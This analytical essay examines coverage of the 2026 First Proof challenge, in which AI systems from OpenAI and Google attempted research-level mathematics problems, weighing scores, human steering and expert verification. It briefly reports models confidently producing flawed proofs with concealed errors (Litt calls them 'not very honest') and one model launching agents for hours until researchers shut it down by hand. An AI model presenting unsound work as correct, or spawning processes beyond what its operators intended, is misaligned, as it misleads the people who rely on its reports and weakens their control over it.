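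This is stronger evidence about Hairer's forecast than the unit distance result, but it is harder to interpret. The problem is far more important, and a crucial suggestion towards proving it sounds like a new insight. But a mathematician directed the work, and nobody can yet follow the whole argument. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof establishes that the hypothesis is true, but it will be easier to judge how much new understanding it contains, and how much of that came from Claude, once somebody has worked through it, as the nine mathematicians did for the unit distance proof.

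Hairer's "complete nonsense" also sounds different after the three results, even though he was speaking only about the present. Gowers wrote in May that mathematicians had probably entered an era in which it would be very difficult to compete with AI at solving problems, even in the unlikely event that progress stalled. If mathematicians did nothing but solve problems, the idea of AI replacing them would no longer be silly. In both of the later results, however, a mathematician brought the question to the model, and a mathematician also steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis. AI did part of a mathematician's job in these cases, and so far mathematicians have used it to do more.

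### Choosing questions and building frameworks

Mathematicians posed all three questions long before computers could attempt them. Erdős asked about unit distances in 1946, the Jacobian conjecture dates from 1884, and Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. The results are evidence about solving problems, the part of research that First Proof tested, and do not show that AI can find a question worth asking. First Proof did not support the Gazette's statement about the other two parts, and the results since February have not refuted it.

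In June, Williams again discussed how mathematicians choose questions, telling the Washington Post that people imagine "a box of conjectures" from which mathematicians pull one and try to prove it. In *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson 2026), she compared the choice to geology. A geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on earth, but that is probably not an interesting question, and scientists have to work out which directions are fruitful. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, also saw choosing questions as the models' weakness. Mathematicians solve a problem as part of a broader programme, Bubeck said, and "these models don't have broader agendas". OpenAI had just announced the unit distance result, so Bubeck had little reason to play down its models.

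The boundary is less clear than this suggests. The unit distance model did not choose Erdős's question, but it chose to try to disprove the conjecture rather than prove it, and it recast a problem about points in a plane as one about number systems. Mathematicians would ordinarily count such recasting as part of developing a framework. Recasting a single problem is much less than building new theories, as Thurston and Hamilton did around the Poincaré conjecture, but it is more than the Gazette's "beyond the reach of AI" implies.

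Gowers guessed in May that AI would soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. There is little direct evidence on this. In June the Harvard staff writer Eric Moskowitz reported on the second round in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, under the subheading "Humans still doing the heavy lifting". According to the article, Srivastava said that AI had so far shown aptitude only at solving problems. Unlike the Gazette's wording, his remark leaves open what AI could do. He also mentioned a colleague who had used AI to generate a hundred research questions over a few months, one of which was "really good", but he gave no comparable figure for a mathematician.

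## Scientific American's changing verdict

Between 9 February and 25 March 2026, Scientific American published four articles and a podcast episode on the first round. Joseph Howlett, a staff reporter with a doctorate in particle physics, wrote all four articles and was the guest on the podcast. On 14 February, the magazine wrote that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". Over the next thirty days, the known score for public AI rose by one problem. The magazine then called the results "surprising" and reported that Williams was "quite impressed".

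### The launch and the Erdős problems

The launch article came out on 9 February under the headline "Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI: Show us your work". Howlett had no results to report, so the article assessed the test itself. Howlett wrote that none of the AI industry's earlier successes in mathematics had been controlled experiments, and that First Proof was an attempt to "clear the smoke". Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was not involved in the project, thought it was a much better experiment than any before it. Sutherland said the problems were brand new and "cannot be found in any LLM's training data".

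This was too generous to the first round. Nobody controlled how entrants used their AI systems, and the organizers could not make companies show how they had produced their answers. Howlett also called the problems "unsolved", although the same article explains that the organizers had solved all ten. Sutherland's assurance about training data no longer held three days later, on 12 February, when Howlett reported that Hairer's sketch for problem 1 had been found in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

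Sutherland also predicted that AI's greatest impact on mathematics in 2026 would come from "its penetration into the day-to-day lives of working mathematicians", not from solving big open problems. That forecast looks weaker now that AI has helped to settle several such problems, including the unit distance conjecture in May and the Riemann hypothesis in November, but the everyday impact may still turn out to be larger.

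The 12 February article was mainly about the 1,179 Paul Erdős problems that a website tracks. Howlett (2026) reported in *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* that AI tools had helped move about 100 of them into the "solved" column since October. Most of this help was literature search. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia, typed problem 339 into ChatGPT and got back a reference to an existing solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven. In many other cases, models had combined known theorems, often in dialogue with a mathematician. Howlett knew of at least two problems for which a model had produced an original, valid proof with little human input.

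Howlett concluded that AI was "still nowhere near" solving major open problems, and even further from replacing mathematicians. The first claim held for fourteen weeks, until OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of Erdős's problems. The article's evidence was sound, but it covered only what AI had done so far and did not measure how far AI was from the next step. Sutherland gave a more accurate assessment in the same article, saying that mathematicians who had tried only earlier models "don't yet fully appreciate" how useful the new ones were.

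This article's displayed headline is "Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math? It depends", and the page's other title is "AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math". Michael Harris, in the notes to his introduction to Kolda's essay, called the second a "secret title" and thought it much closer to the AI industry's view of itself. But he found that the mathematicians' comments in the article accurately reflected their ambivalence.

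Harris has a point about the second half of the title, which turns the headline's question into an answer. The first half is fair, and "uncovers" is a good word for solutions that mostly existed already. Some of Howlett's sources did expect a transformation, but they had moved closer to the industry. Sawhney, who said AI was "going to change the subject", had taken leave from Columbia to work for OpenAI. Carlo Pagano, who said it would change how mathematicians work, had started a joint position at Google DeepMind that week and later co-wrote the Aletheia paper. Howlett disclosed both moves. The article mentions no such connection for Litt, who said certain corners of the internet had "vastly overhyped" every individual result.

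The article also reported that claimed solutions were flooding the organizers' inboxes by Monday 9 February, during the test week, and that a chat server devoted to the challenge soon had hundreds of members. Many of them lacked the expertise to judge what their models had written. Williams said that a model would come up with a solution 90 percent of the time and "sound confident about it". Litt had looked at many of the circulating proofs and found them largely bogus, although a few might be correct. Howlett warned that even by Saturday it might not be clear whether the models had succeeded.

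### The first results, 14 February

Howlett's next article, published that Saturday, opened with "The verdict, it seems, is in". Howlett wrote that the "immediate takeaway" from First Proof was that AI "is not about to replace mathematicians". The organizers had released their proofs only that morning. In the same article, Howlett cautioned that it was too soon to say how many problems AI had solved without human help, and that experts would need days to vet the submissions.

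Scientific American's headline was "AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed". The page's other title differs only in naming First Proof. The headline was more careful than the article's first sentence, unlike at the Times and the Gazette, where the text was more careful than its presentation.

Howlett's evidence was that the public models had solved two problems in the organizers' tests and that no LLM had come close to solving all ten. Both statements still hold, since the best single system solved six. But they are weak evidence about whether AI can replace mathematicians, because even a perfect score would have covered only the last stage of research, and a poor score reflects only the models available that week. Ten months later AI has still not replaced mathematicians, so the opening sentence has been right so far, but the first round gave little reason to believe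 it.

Another sentence in the article was proved wrong within the week. Howlett wrote that "outside submissions didn't seem to fare much better" than the public models, which had solved two problems. OpenAI's model had solved five and Aletheia six. The organizers already had Google DeepMind's proofs when the article appeared, but the article does not mention them. Howlett did have OpenAI's list of six claimed solutions and was right to report doubts about it, but five of the six turned out to be correct.

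The mathematicians Howlett quoted reacted very differently to these early results:

- Litt had expected "maybe two to three unambiguously correct solutions from publicly available models", and would have found ten very surprising.
- Scott Armstrong of Sorbonne University had heard from colleagues who were "in shock", and said the tools were coming to change mathematics now.
- Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge who had recently used AI to solve an Erdős problem, thought the models "seem to have struggled" and was "somewhat disappointed".

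Howlett, Barreto and Litt differed mainly in what they had expected. Howlett wrote that even a few valid solutions would probably have been impossible just months before, and someone comparing February with the previous summer had good reason to be shocked. Barreto had already seen AI solve an open problem and was hoping for more. Litt's forecast was the most precise and proved correct, since the count for public models rose only from two to three.

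The article does not mention that Armstrong had also entered the test, with Kempe and Munos. Armstrong was therefore well informed, but not quite an outside observer. Barreto's disappointment with public models became outdated. He and Liam Price later used the public model GPT-5.4 Pro to get the first solution to one of the unsolved research problems in Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. The mathematician who contributed the problem planned to write up the solution for publication.

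Abouzaid commented on the quality of the proofs, saying that the correct AI solutions he had seen had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics", whereas "we're trying to build the mathematics of the 21st century". This was an expert's first impression of a small sample. The two correct proofs from the organizers' tests were both on problems with closely related published work, and he had had only hours to look at most of the other submissions. He was also surprised by how much labour the AI companies had put in.

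Several submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues between people and models, although the rules did not allow human mathematical input. Williams asked, "Once there's humans involved, how do we judge how much is human and how ..." This became the most important difficulty in the following weeks.

### The reassessment, 16 March

Howlett returned to the first round in Scientific American on 16 March, two days after the organizers announced the second. The headline was "As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future", and the line below it said that the dust had settled and the results were surprising. Howlett described a "sea change" in mathematics research, in which the best public models had begun to prove minor theorems of real use to mathematicians, and wrote that some experts considered the first round a pivotal moment.

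Williams said that the organizers were "quite impressed with how the AI models did" and that the problems were at the forefront of what models could solve, "perhaps together with experts". Litt said the performance was "higher than I expected". As many as eight of the ten problems now appeared to have at least a partial AI solution.

The biggest change since 14 February was that Google DeepMind had published its results. Aletheia's solutions to problems 2, 7 and 8 account for three of the eight. OpenAI's list had also become more reliable once the company withdrew its proof of problem 2, and its other five proofs appeared correct. Mathematicians had had a month to read everything.

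Howlett was also answering a different question in March. The February article opened with whether AI would replace mathematicians and mainly counted the successes of public models, which came to two of ten. The March article was about how fast AI was improving and counted every system's successes, which came to eight of ten. These questions made the first score sound like a failure and the second like a breakthrough. If Howlett had asked in March whether AI was about to replace mathematicians, the answer might well have been the same as in February.

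Litt's two statements are also consistent. His February forecast was about public models, and their results matched it. In March he was surprised by the performance as a whole, which included the companies' unreleased systems. Williams's statements are harder to compare, because the February article quoted her only on human involvement. Her phrase "perhaps together with experts" also allows for solutions that would not count as autonomous.

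Litt's criticism of the wrong proofs barely changed. On 12 February he said the models were "generating a huge amount of garbage". In March he said they had solved maybe eight problems between them but had "also produced thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The errors were hard to spot because a model might overstate a published result or bury a crucial mistake in a long calculation. "Students make errors, but they're definitely not trying to make errors," Litt said, adding that the models "are not very honest".

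Abouzaid said the organizers had learned how hard it can be to check AI proofs. Some mistakes were hard to anticipate because no human who knew what the words meant would make them. In the launch article, Howlett had described using AI to speed up the tedious parts of research, but if an expert needs days to check a proof of a lemma, the AI may not have saved any time. Litt worried that a flood of such proofs would overwhelm the people who check them, and said the profession was not adapting.

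The two companies differed more in this respect than Scientific American's March article suggested. It reported that both had posted responses to all ten problems, but Aletheia gave no answer to four, either stating that it had found no solution or running out of time. Feng and colleagues had designed it to do this because they believed that many researchers would accept fewer solutions in exchange for greater accuracy. OpenAI did respond to all ten, and about half of its attempts were wrong or still in doubt. Each of the two versions of Aletheia that were run still produced at least one wrong answer, but a mathematician reading its preferred solutions would have found far less garbage than Litt described.

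### Why the companies did better than the public

The March article gave the most attention to what it called "An Unexplained Gap". Google and OpenAI had solved eight problems between them, and everyone else had solved three. Howlett thought this challenged the idea that AI would democratize mathematics by letting more people contribute.

The article does not name the third problem the public solved. The companies presumably solved it too, because otherwise the overall total would be nine. The public may also have solved more than three. Experts examined the companies' proofs closely, but nobody worked through the many proofs on social media and chat servers, where Litt had seen a few that might be correct.

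Howlett suggested that the companies might have had better unreleased models, better scaffolds, or undisclosed help from human mathematicians. Both companies had by then published accounts relevant to these explanations. OpenAI described how its model's score rose during the week, and Feng and colleagues gave separate results for the two versions of Aletheia.

| System | Underlying model | Problems solved |
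|---|---|---|
| Organizers' tests | ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, both public | 9, 10 |
| OpenAI, first weekend | an unreleased model, still in training | 9, 10 |
| OpenAI, end of the week | later versions of the same model | 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 |
| Aletheia A | the same base model as the public Gemini 3 Deep Think | 2, 5, 9, 10 |
| Aletheia B | Google's January 2026 base model | 2, 7, 8 (by majority), 9, 10 |

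OpenAI's results support the first explanation. James Lee, a researcher at the company, tried the new model on the problems over the first weekend, and it solved the same two as the public models. As training went on, it solved problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4. Lee described watching it "get tangibly smarter day by day". But other things changed besides the training. Staff sometimes told later versions to retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts, and a week allows many more attempts than a weekend.

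Aletheia A is the best evidence for the scaffold. It ran on the same base model as a product available to subscribers, yet it solved problems 2 and 5, which the public models had failed to solve in the organizers' tests. A newer version of Deep Think may explain part of the difference, since Feng and colleagues specify only the version "as of February 2026". But Aletheia B solved one more problem than Aletheia A on what seems to be an older model, so a newer model does not explain much of Google's success. Neither version solved six problems alone. Google reached that score with two runs and a choice between them, and Feng and colleagues admitted that they had drawn on their own expertise to make that choice.

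The public also had scaffolds, but these helped solve only one more problem. Computing power may explain why. Aletheia uses one component to write a candidate proof and another to check it, repeating the process until a proof passes. On problem 7, this took about ten times as much computation as the team had previously seen. When Armstrong and colleagues allowed a model to use an unlimited number of agents, it kept launching new ones for hours until they shut it down by hand. They also found that a person copying text between models soon becomes the bottleneck, which is less of a problem for a company that has already automated the copying.

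OpenAI's model did have human help, but the company had disclosed this by March. On 20 February it wrote that its staff had asked the model to expand or clarify some proofs after hearing from experts. They also passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. Harris considered this input "strictly against the rules". The suggestions about strategy are the hardest to defend, since the rules excluded human input for any mathematical idea. Asking for a clearer explanation is closer to what a referee does.

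OpenAI's account also weakens a safeguard that Williams had described to Howlett in February, the one-week limit. She said the organizers chose it carefully. It was less time than she and a co-author had needed for problem 3, so people working without AI would probably not finish. OpenAI wrote that an academic department with the right specialists "could conceivably solve many of the problems in one week". The limit made it unlikely that a single person had written the proofs, but it could not rule out substantial help from a large team. Google reported "absolutely no human intervention" in generating its solutions, but nobody outside the company could verify that.

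The scaffold and the computing power to run it probably explain most of Google's result, while a better model with some human steering is the most likely explanation for OpenAI's. Later evidence supports the explanation for Google. In the second round, Abouzaid and colleagues found that academic teams could build harnesses that improved on the public models inside them, though at "a substantial financial cost". If money is the main obstacle, releasing a company's latest model will not by itself close the gap.

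The second round could have settled the question. Williams told Howlett in March that it was meant to sort out such uncertainties, and Abouzaid said then that a company could enter an unreleased model if the organizers ran it themselves. By the time of the test, the organizers had decided to accept only public models. That rule kept out Aletheia, as Nature reported, so nobody has measured the gap between internal and public models under controlled conditions. In *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, Howlett (2026) still called the February results "mixed", but now because the companies' internal efforts had vastly outperformed their public models.

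### The podcast, 25 March

Howlett discussed the first round with host Kendra Pierre-Louis in Scientific American's podcast episode *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026), which podcast apps list as *Can AI do math, or does it just act like a calculator?* (2026). Howlett did not answer either question. Asked whether AI was one more tool for mathematicians or would fundamentally change their work, Howlett said it was "kind of too early to say".

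The episode gives simpler scores than the March article. Howlett gave OpenAI five and Google six, without mentioning the disagreement over problem 8 or the combined total of eight. Howlett credited the public with solving only problems 9 and 10, one fewer than Howlett had reported nine days earlier. Howlett also called OpenAI's process "unknown", although the company had published a partial account of it a month before. A listener would get a fair idea of the gap, but little sense of how far the companies had explained it.

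The episode helps clarify Abouzaid's remark about 19th-century mathematics, which the February article had left unexplained. Mathematicians often prove something by inventing a concept that makes the problem easier to think about, which may then lead to further results. Howlett said AI seemed only to assemble existing tools in new ways. Its proofs tended to be roundabout and to rely on brute force, so a reader could accept every step and still not see why the conclusion had to be true.

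Howlett then described an exception, an AI proof that several mathematicians had reviewed on a discussion server. They found it correct and "quite beautiful", with an approach they would never have thought of. Howlett did not identify the problem, so the example is hard to check, but later results are consistent with it. Abouzaid and colleagues reported AI arguments that differed from the human solutions on three of the second round's ten problems. But they also found that the systems did best when a problem resembled something already in the literature, which is closer to Abouzaid's first impression.

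Some of the mathematicians Howlett interviewed had shortened their timelines for AI because of the first round. Others insisted that AI could never be more than a tool, because it could not turn its curiosity in new directions. Howlett admitted to being "bummed out" by the thought of AI solving the big problems, and to wanting the story to include a person who had been stuck on the proof late at night. Several mathematicians had disagreed, telling Howlett that they wanted to know what was true and did not mind whether a person or an AI found it.

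## Reports that stressed success, and the company accounts behind them

While Scientific American was revising its verdict, four other outlets published more favourable ones. Only Quanta Magazine, the most authoritative of the four on mathematics, interviewed independent mathematicians. The other three were technology news sites that relied mostly on statements and papers from OpenAI and Google. Their verdicts can be no more reliable than the companies' accounts, which are more cautious than the headlines.

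### Five "impossible" problems

The earliest of these articles, *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* (Harvey 2026), appeared on the technology site eWeek on 16 February, two days after OpenAI posted its proofs. It had first run in The Neuron, an AI newsletter from the same publisher. Its source for the score was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and it quoted no outside mathematician on the proofs.

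The number in the headline was sound, but the headline left out Harvey's qualification that the model had "likely" solved at least five problems. Harvey also mentioned that OpenAI had first claimed six and then "walked one back". OpenAI had therefore begun to scale back its claim within two days of first making it, before its longer statement of 20 February. The remaining five solutions still appeared correct a month later.

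"Impossible" was never a good description of the problems, since the organizers had already solved all ten and the article itself notes that public models had solved two. Harvey's text calls them "genuinely hard", which is fair. Other outlets used "impossible" to refer to the problems' secrecy rather than their difficulty. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) describes problems designed to be impossible for a model to have seen before. That claim was also too strong, because a web archive held Hairer's sketch for problem 1.

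Harvey also wrote that the test left room for "No pattern matching. Just raw mathematical reasoning." First Proof could not rule out pattern matching. The organizers kept their own proofs off the internet, but a model could still have learned the relevant methods from published papers, as any mathematician would.

A more serious error was Harvey's claim on 16 February that OpenAI "didn't feed the model proof strategies". Four days later, OpenAI disclosed that its staff had sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry. Harvey could not have known this at the time, but the article stated as fact something that only OpenAI could know.

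Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* summarized the statement of 20 February as a correction, although OpenAI still claimed the five successes that eWeek had celebrated. Both headlines are defensible, but eWeek's left out the failed claim, and Digital Watch's left out that half the problems probably had correct proofs.

The Sociable's "mixed, but remarkable", published on 6 March, is a fairer summary than either headline, but the rest of the article is less reliable. It reverses the order of OpenAI's claims, reporting that the company first counted five solutions and that Pachocki "later updated that number to six". It does not mention Google, whose agent Aletheia scored highest in the round and whose proofs had been public for more than two weeks. It also tells readers to wait for a formal peer review, though nobody had arranged one.

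The article repeats a report that mathematicians had found potential holes in at least one of OpenAI's six proofs. Scientific American had published that report in almost the same words on 14 February. By March, OpenAI had withdrawn one of the six proofs, so the warning was three weeks out of date.

The Sociable covered the issue of human help better than eWeek did. It pointed out that First Proof's rules excluded human mathematical input, which made OpenAI's work with experts "a point of scrutiny".

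### How OpenAI reached its count

Pachocki described the experiment as a side project that OpenAI did in a week, mostly by querying a model still in training, and said the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired". The statement of 20 February said the process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation".

OpenAI never said without qualification that it had solved the problems. It based both counts on feedback from experts, but did not name them in the statement or give a tally of their opinions.

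The withdrawn proof was for problem 2, in representation theory, the study of symmetries through matrices. OpenAI said it changed its mind because of the organizers' official commentary and further analysis by the mathematical community. The commentary, *First Proof Solutions and Comments* by Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, came out only at the deadline, so the company's experts had first judged the proofs without the official solution. They were wrong about one proof in six, a modest error rate for a hurried week, but a good reason not to treat a company's first count as an established result.

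OpenAI did not say what was wrong with the proof. Some attempts by public models had answered an easier version of the question, and OpenAI's model may have done the same.

It is harder to tell how much the staff contributed to the other five. They had suggested strategies to retry, asked for clearer proofs, brought in ChatGPT and picked the best of what OpenAI called "a few attempts". In its statement, OpenAI did not specify which problems received which kinds of help. According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, the researchers had not kept clear records of their exchanges with the model. OpenAI instead added an appendix to its proofs with prompts that "aim to simulate" those exchanges. The appendix can illustrate the kind of help the model received, but it cannot show what anyone actually told it about problem 6.

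The Stack also reported that OpenAI had since found a prompting technique that it believed would give similar results without human intervention, but had tried it on only one of the proofs. Testing it on all ten would have been more informative, although the official solutions were public by then, so OpenAI would have had to show that the model had not seen them.

Problems 9 and 10 probably involved the least steering, because the model solved them over the first weekend, when staff had few earlier attempts to suggest retrying. But these are also the two problems that public models solved. The evidence for autonomy is therefore weakest for problems 4, 5 and 6, the ones that made OpenAI's result impressive.

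### How Google ran Aletheia

Google's account is much more detailed. It was the main source for InfoQ's *Google’s Aletheia Advances the State of the Art*, an April article for software developers whose full headline credits Aletheia with "Fully Autonomous Agentic Math Research". Feng and colleagues, who ran the experiment, described these steps:

1. Staff copied each problem from the organizers' file and pasted it into Aletheia without changing a word.
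2. Aletheia generated a candidate proof, checked it and revised it, until a proof passed its internal check or the agent gave up.
3. Gemini 3 Deep Think received the candidate with a fixed prompt telling it to act as a reviewer for a leading journal. It had to analyse the problem independently, check the proof line by line and declare it correct, wrong or fixable. If it chose "fixable", it had to write out a complete corrected version.
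4. Mathematicians read the final text. They did not edit it or ask the AI to explain anything, even when they did not understand a point.

In response to the checking prompt, Deep Think also typeset the proof, so nobody had to edit it even for formatting. Google ran the procedure with both versions of the agent, Aletheia A and Aletheia B. Neither gave a final answer to problems 1, 3, 4 or 6. Aletheia B did produce an answer to problem 3, but it failed the check.

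InfoQ praised Aletheia for declining these problems "rather than hallucinating a convincing but flawed answer". Aletheia deserves credit for this, but it missed some of its errors on the other six problems. Its two versions produced twelve proofs, and experts judged nine of them correct by majority verdict. The automatic check had also approved the other three. It marked two correct, and it judged the third fixable and rewrote it without removing the fatal error.

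The third was Aletheia A's answer to problem 7. The argument involves a symmetry that moves every point of a space and, when applied twice, returns each point to where it started. The points therefore fall into pairs, which implies that the space's Euler characteristic, a number that summarizes its shape, is even, but only if the space satisfies certain finiteness conditions. The proof did not establish those conditions. The organizers' commentary had warned about the same fallacy.

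The mistake is hard for a machine to catch. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a later study of automatic proof-checking, used Aletheia's two answers to problem 7 as a test case, treating A's as invalid and B's as valid. It describes the error in A's as "highly concealed". GPT-5.4 had trouble writing a precise disproof, partly because explicit counterexamples are scarce online. To test whether their checker could identify the real error, the researchers first had to remove the second half of the answer and state an assumption that specialists usually leave unspoken. Google therefore still needed people to find out which of Aletheia's proofs were right, even though Aletheia could generate them on its own.

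InfoQ did include some of Google's own warnings. It quoted an earlier paper on Aletheia that called the agent "more prone to errors than human experts" and said it tended to misread ambiguous questions in whatever way made them easiest to answer. Something similar happened on problem 5, where Aletheia B used an outdated meaning of "slice filtration". The experts thought the question was ambiguous, but they classed the answer as a misinterpretation and did not check the rest of the mathematics.

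### What the experts meant by "correct"

For the assessment by Google's experts, Feng and colleagues defined a "correct" proof as "publishable after minor revisions, within the established range of the peer review process". They said this was consistent with the standards the organizers had voiced during the test.

Problem 2, the one OpenAI failed to solve, shows how the definition worked in practice. Nelson had asked for a single function W that would work for every representation π of a certain type. For each π, there had to be a second function V, which could depend on π, that made an integral combining W and V finite and nonzero for every value of a parameter s.

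Aletheia A chose a W that is zero outside a small region where s has no effect on the integral. It then only had to find, for each π, one V that made the integral nonzero. It argued by contradiction, supposing that for some π every V it tried gave zero. Every π has a conductor, which specifies the largest group in a certain sequence that leaves some nonzero vector of π unchanged. Using Fourier analysis on a finite set, Aletheia A showed that if all those integrals were zero, a larger group in the sequence would leave a nonzero vector unchanged. This contradicts the definition of the conductor, so at least one V must work.

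The proof cited two papers from the 1980s without saying which results it was using. First Proof's FAQ required precise statement numbers, so the answer did not strictly meet the rules. Feng and colleagues supplied the two references in a note and called the proof otherwise "flawless". They acknowledged that many of Aletheia's other solutions also broke the citation rule, but argued that these solutions met the standard mathematicians apply in published work.

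That seems a reasonable way to judge mathematics, since a referee would ask for the missing references and accept the paper. But it means "solved" describes a proof that still needs some work from a person.

These were the verdicts on the preferred answer to each problem, along with what the experts thought of the other version's answer:

| Problem | Experts who rated the preferred answer correct | The other version's answer |
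|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 4 | correct |
| 5 | 4 of 4 | misread the question |
| 7 | 3 of 3 | critically flawed |
| 8 | 5 of 7 | inadequate |
| 9 | 4 of 4 | correct |
| 10 | 2 of 2 | correct |

For problems 2 and 5, the paper's summary lists four votes, but its detailed discussion lists three. The verdict was unanimous either way, so the discrepancy does not affect the score.

The vote on problem 8 started out unanimous too. Before the deadline, three outside specialists in symplectic geometry had judged Aletheia B's proof correct. A mathematician at Google then expressed reservations, so the team asked more people. In the end, three of four specialists and two of three mathematicians in neighbouring fields rated the proof correct, and the other two called it incomplete.

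The problem is whether a surface made of flat pieces can be smoothed while keeping a special geometric property. Aletheia smoothed the surface near its corners and then had to extend the smoothing along the edges. One doubter called this extension "the shakiest part" and wanted more detail. The public models had gone wrong at a similar stage. One supporter would not call the proof perfect, but thought it "reasonable to count it as a correct proof".

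The experts split five to two over how much revision counts as minor, which journal referees often disagree about too. They did not differ over whether the theorem had been proved.

The unanimous votes also deserve some caution, because three experts can agree and still be too generous. Three experts approved Aletheia A's answer to problem 8 before the deadline, after what Feng and colleagues called "quick appraisals". On closer reading, at least one saw gaps that were "arguably errors", and Google changed the verdict to inadequate. Google reduced this risk by publishing the proofs and linking to public discussion of each one, so the votes on problems 2, 7, 9 and 10 have more support than the numbers in the table alone.

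On problem 7, by contrast, Google doubted a proof that experts later found correct. In its e-mail to the organizers before the deadline, it marked Aletheia A's answer "Incorrect" and Aletheia B's "Incorrect?". The team doubted the second proof because it had arrived late, they had little expertise in the subject, and past experience suggested that a solution this complex was probably wrong.

At the deadline, Google believed it had solved five problems and OpenAI believed it had solved six. Within two weeks, both companies had revised those counts, Google to six and OpenAI to five.

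### Did human help break the rules?

Michael Harris made the strongest criticism of OpenAI in his introduction to Kolda's essay, where he accused the company's staff of breaking the rules by suggesting strategies. The Stack's subheading also referred to "rule-breaking human prompting". Anthropic (2026), a competitor of both companies, was milder, writing in a February research roundup that "the details of how the problems were solved matter a lot".

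Harris supported his charge by quoting Scientific American, which said the rules disallowed "human mathematical input or prodding". The FAQ was narrower, ruling out mathematical input and help in isolating the core of the problem but not mentioning prodding. Telling a model to try again is prodding, but it contains no mathematics. Choosing which of its earlier strategies it should retry is harder to excuse, because someone has to judge which one is promising.

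On a natural reading of the FAQ, choosing which of the model's strategies to pursue counts as help in isolating the core of the problem. OpenAI could fairly answer that the model came up with the strategies itself. But a stuck mathematician often has several ideas and does not know which to pursue, so an adviser who picks the right one gives valuable help.

Feng and colleagues at Google defended looser readings of the rules to explain how they had interpreted them for their own entry, not to reply to Harris. They found the rules ambiguous, and thought a proof might still count as autonomous after a request for clarification if the full transcript was public. But they also saw the objection that only an expert knows which step to question in problems this difficult, and Abouzaid and colleagues had wanted to learn what AI could do "without an expert in the loop".

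OpenAI's requests for clarification do not meet Google's condition, because outsiders have no full transcript to inspect. An expert who asks "why is this step true?" points the model to the weak step, and outsiders cannot tell whether the experts did more than that.

Choosing among attempts is a problem for Google too. InfoQ contrasted OpenAI's selection of the best outputs with "DeepMind's strict zero-shot automation", but Google's experts also chose between two answers to each problem. Aletheia A solved four problems and Aletheia B five, so choosing at random would have given an average score of 4.5. Expert selection added about one and a half problems compared with chance, or one compared with always using B's answer. OpenAI chose from an unspecified number of attempts, so readers cannot make the same calculation for its score.

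Google's team also started a third version of Aletheia, which forced the agent to spend more computation on each proof, but stopped it to save money after it had answered problems 2 and 9. To keep to two attempts per problem, they held back Aletheia B on those two problems until the evening of the deadline and did not read its answers until afterwards. The third version did not raise the score, because Aletheia A had solved both problems anyway. But Feng and colleagues noted that their study did not represent all of Google's efforts on First Proof, and they did not describe what other teams had tried.

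An example from Feng and colleagues shows how much a little human help can accomplish. Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff used the public version of Gemini 3 Deep Think on problem 10, sampling several outputs and combining the best parts. The resulting method was, in theory, as fast as the one Aletheia A had found, and it took much less computation to find. Feng and colleagues did not count this as strictly autonomous. If combining outputs by hand rules out that label, some of OpenAI's solutions should not have it either.

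OpenAI does not deserve to be accused of cheating. Abouzaid and colleagues had not enforced any rules in the first round, which they called "an informal collaborative experiment" in June. OpenAI disclosed its main interventions within a week of posting its proofs, and it described its supervision as limited, without claiming that the model had worked alone. But not all five of its solutions were autonomous in the sense the organizers intended, and OpenAI's statement does not give enough detail to determine how many were.

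Google has a much better case. Its prompts and raw outputs are public, and the organizers had its proofs before the deadline. Readers can therefore check what the agents received and produced, but they cannot rule out other runs or human intervention along the way. Scientific American noted in March that Google's "absolutely no human intervention" was the sort of claim the second round's requirements would verify. On the available evidence, "autonomous" fairly describes how Aletheia wrote its proofs, but the score of six also depended on experts who knew which proof to prefer.

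### "Finished graduate school"

On 13 April, Quanta Magazine gave the first round one paragraph in a long article on how AI was changing mathematics. It wrote that if the 2025 Olympiad results were the moment AI models entered an ambitious college programme in mathematics, the First Proof results were "arguably the moment they finished graduate school". It added that the models had solved over half the problems "with varying levels of autonomy", the most accurate short description of human involvement in the four articles.

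The article quotes more than a dozen people, most of them university mathematicians. Some had connections to the industry, including Ernest Ryu, who had left the University of California, Los Angeles, for a job at OpenAI, and several who had worked with Google DeepMind on the results they described. Others, such as Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist at the Institute for Advanced Study, worried about what mathematicians might lose. These sources are far better than a company statement. But the comparison with graduate school is the writer's own, and the article includes only one mathematician's view of First Proof, in a line from an essay by Daniel Litt.

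The comparison is a reasonable measure of difficulty. Scientific American had described the lemmas as small problems a mathematician might give to a talented graduate student, and Kolda thought they would normally require at least a graduate student with specialized knowledge. But the AI systems showed more breadth than a typical graduate student. Aletheia's six solutions ranged from representation theory to numerical linear algebra, and hardly anyone finishing a doctorate could write publishable proofs in all of those subjects, let alone in a week.

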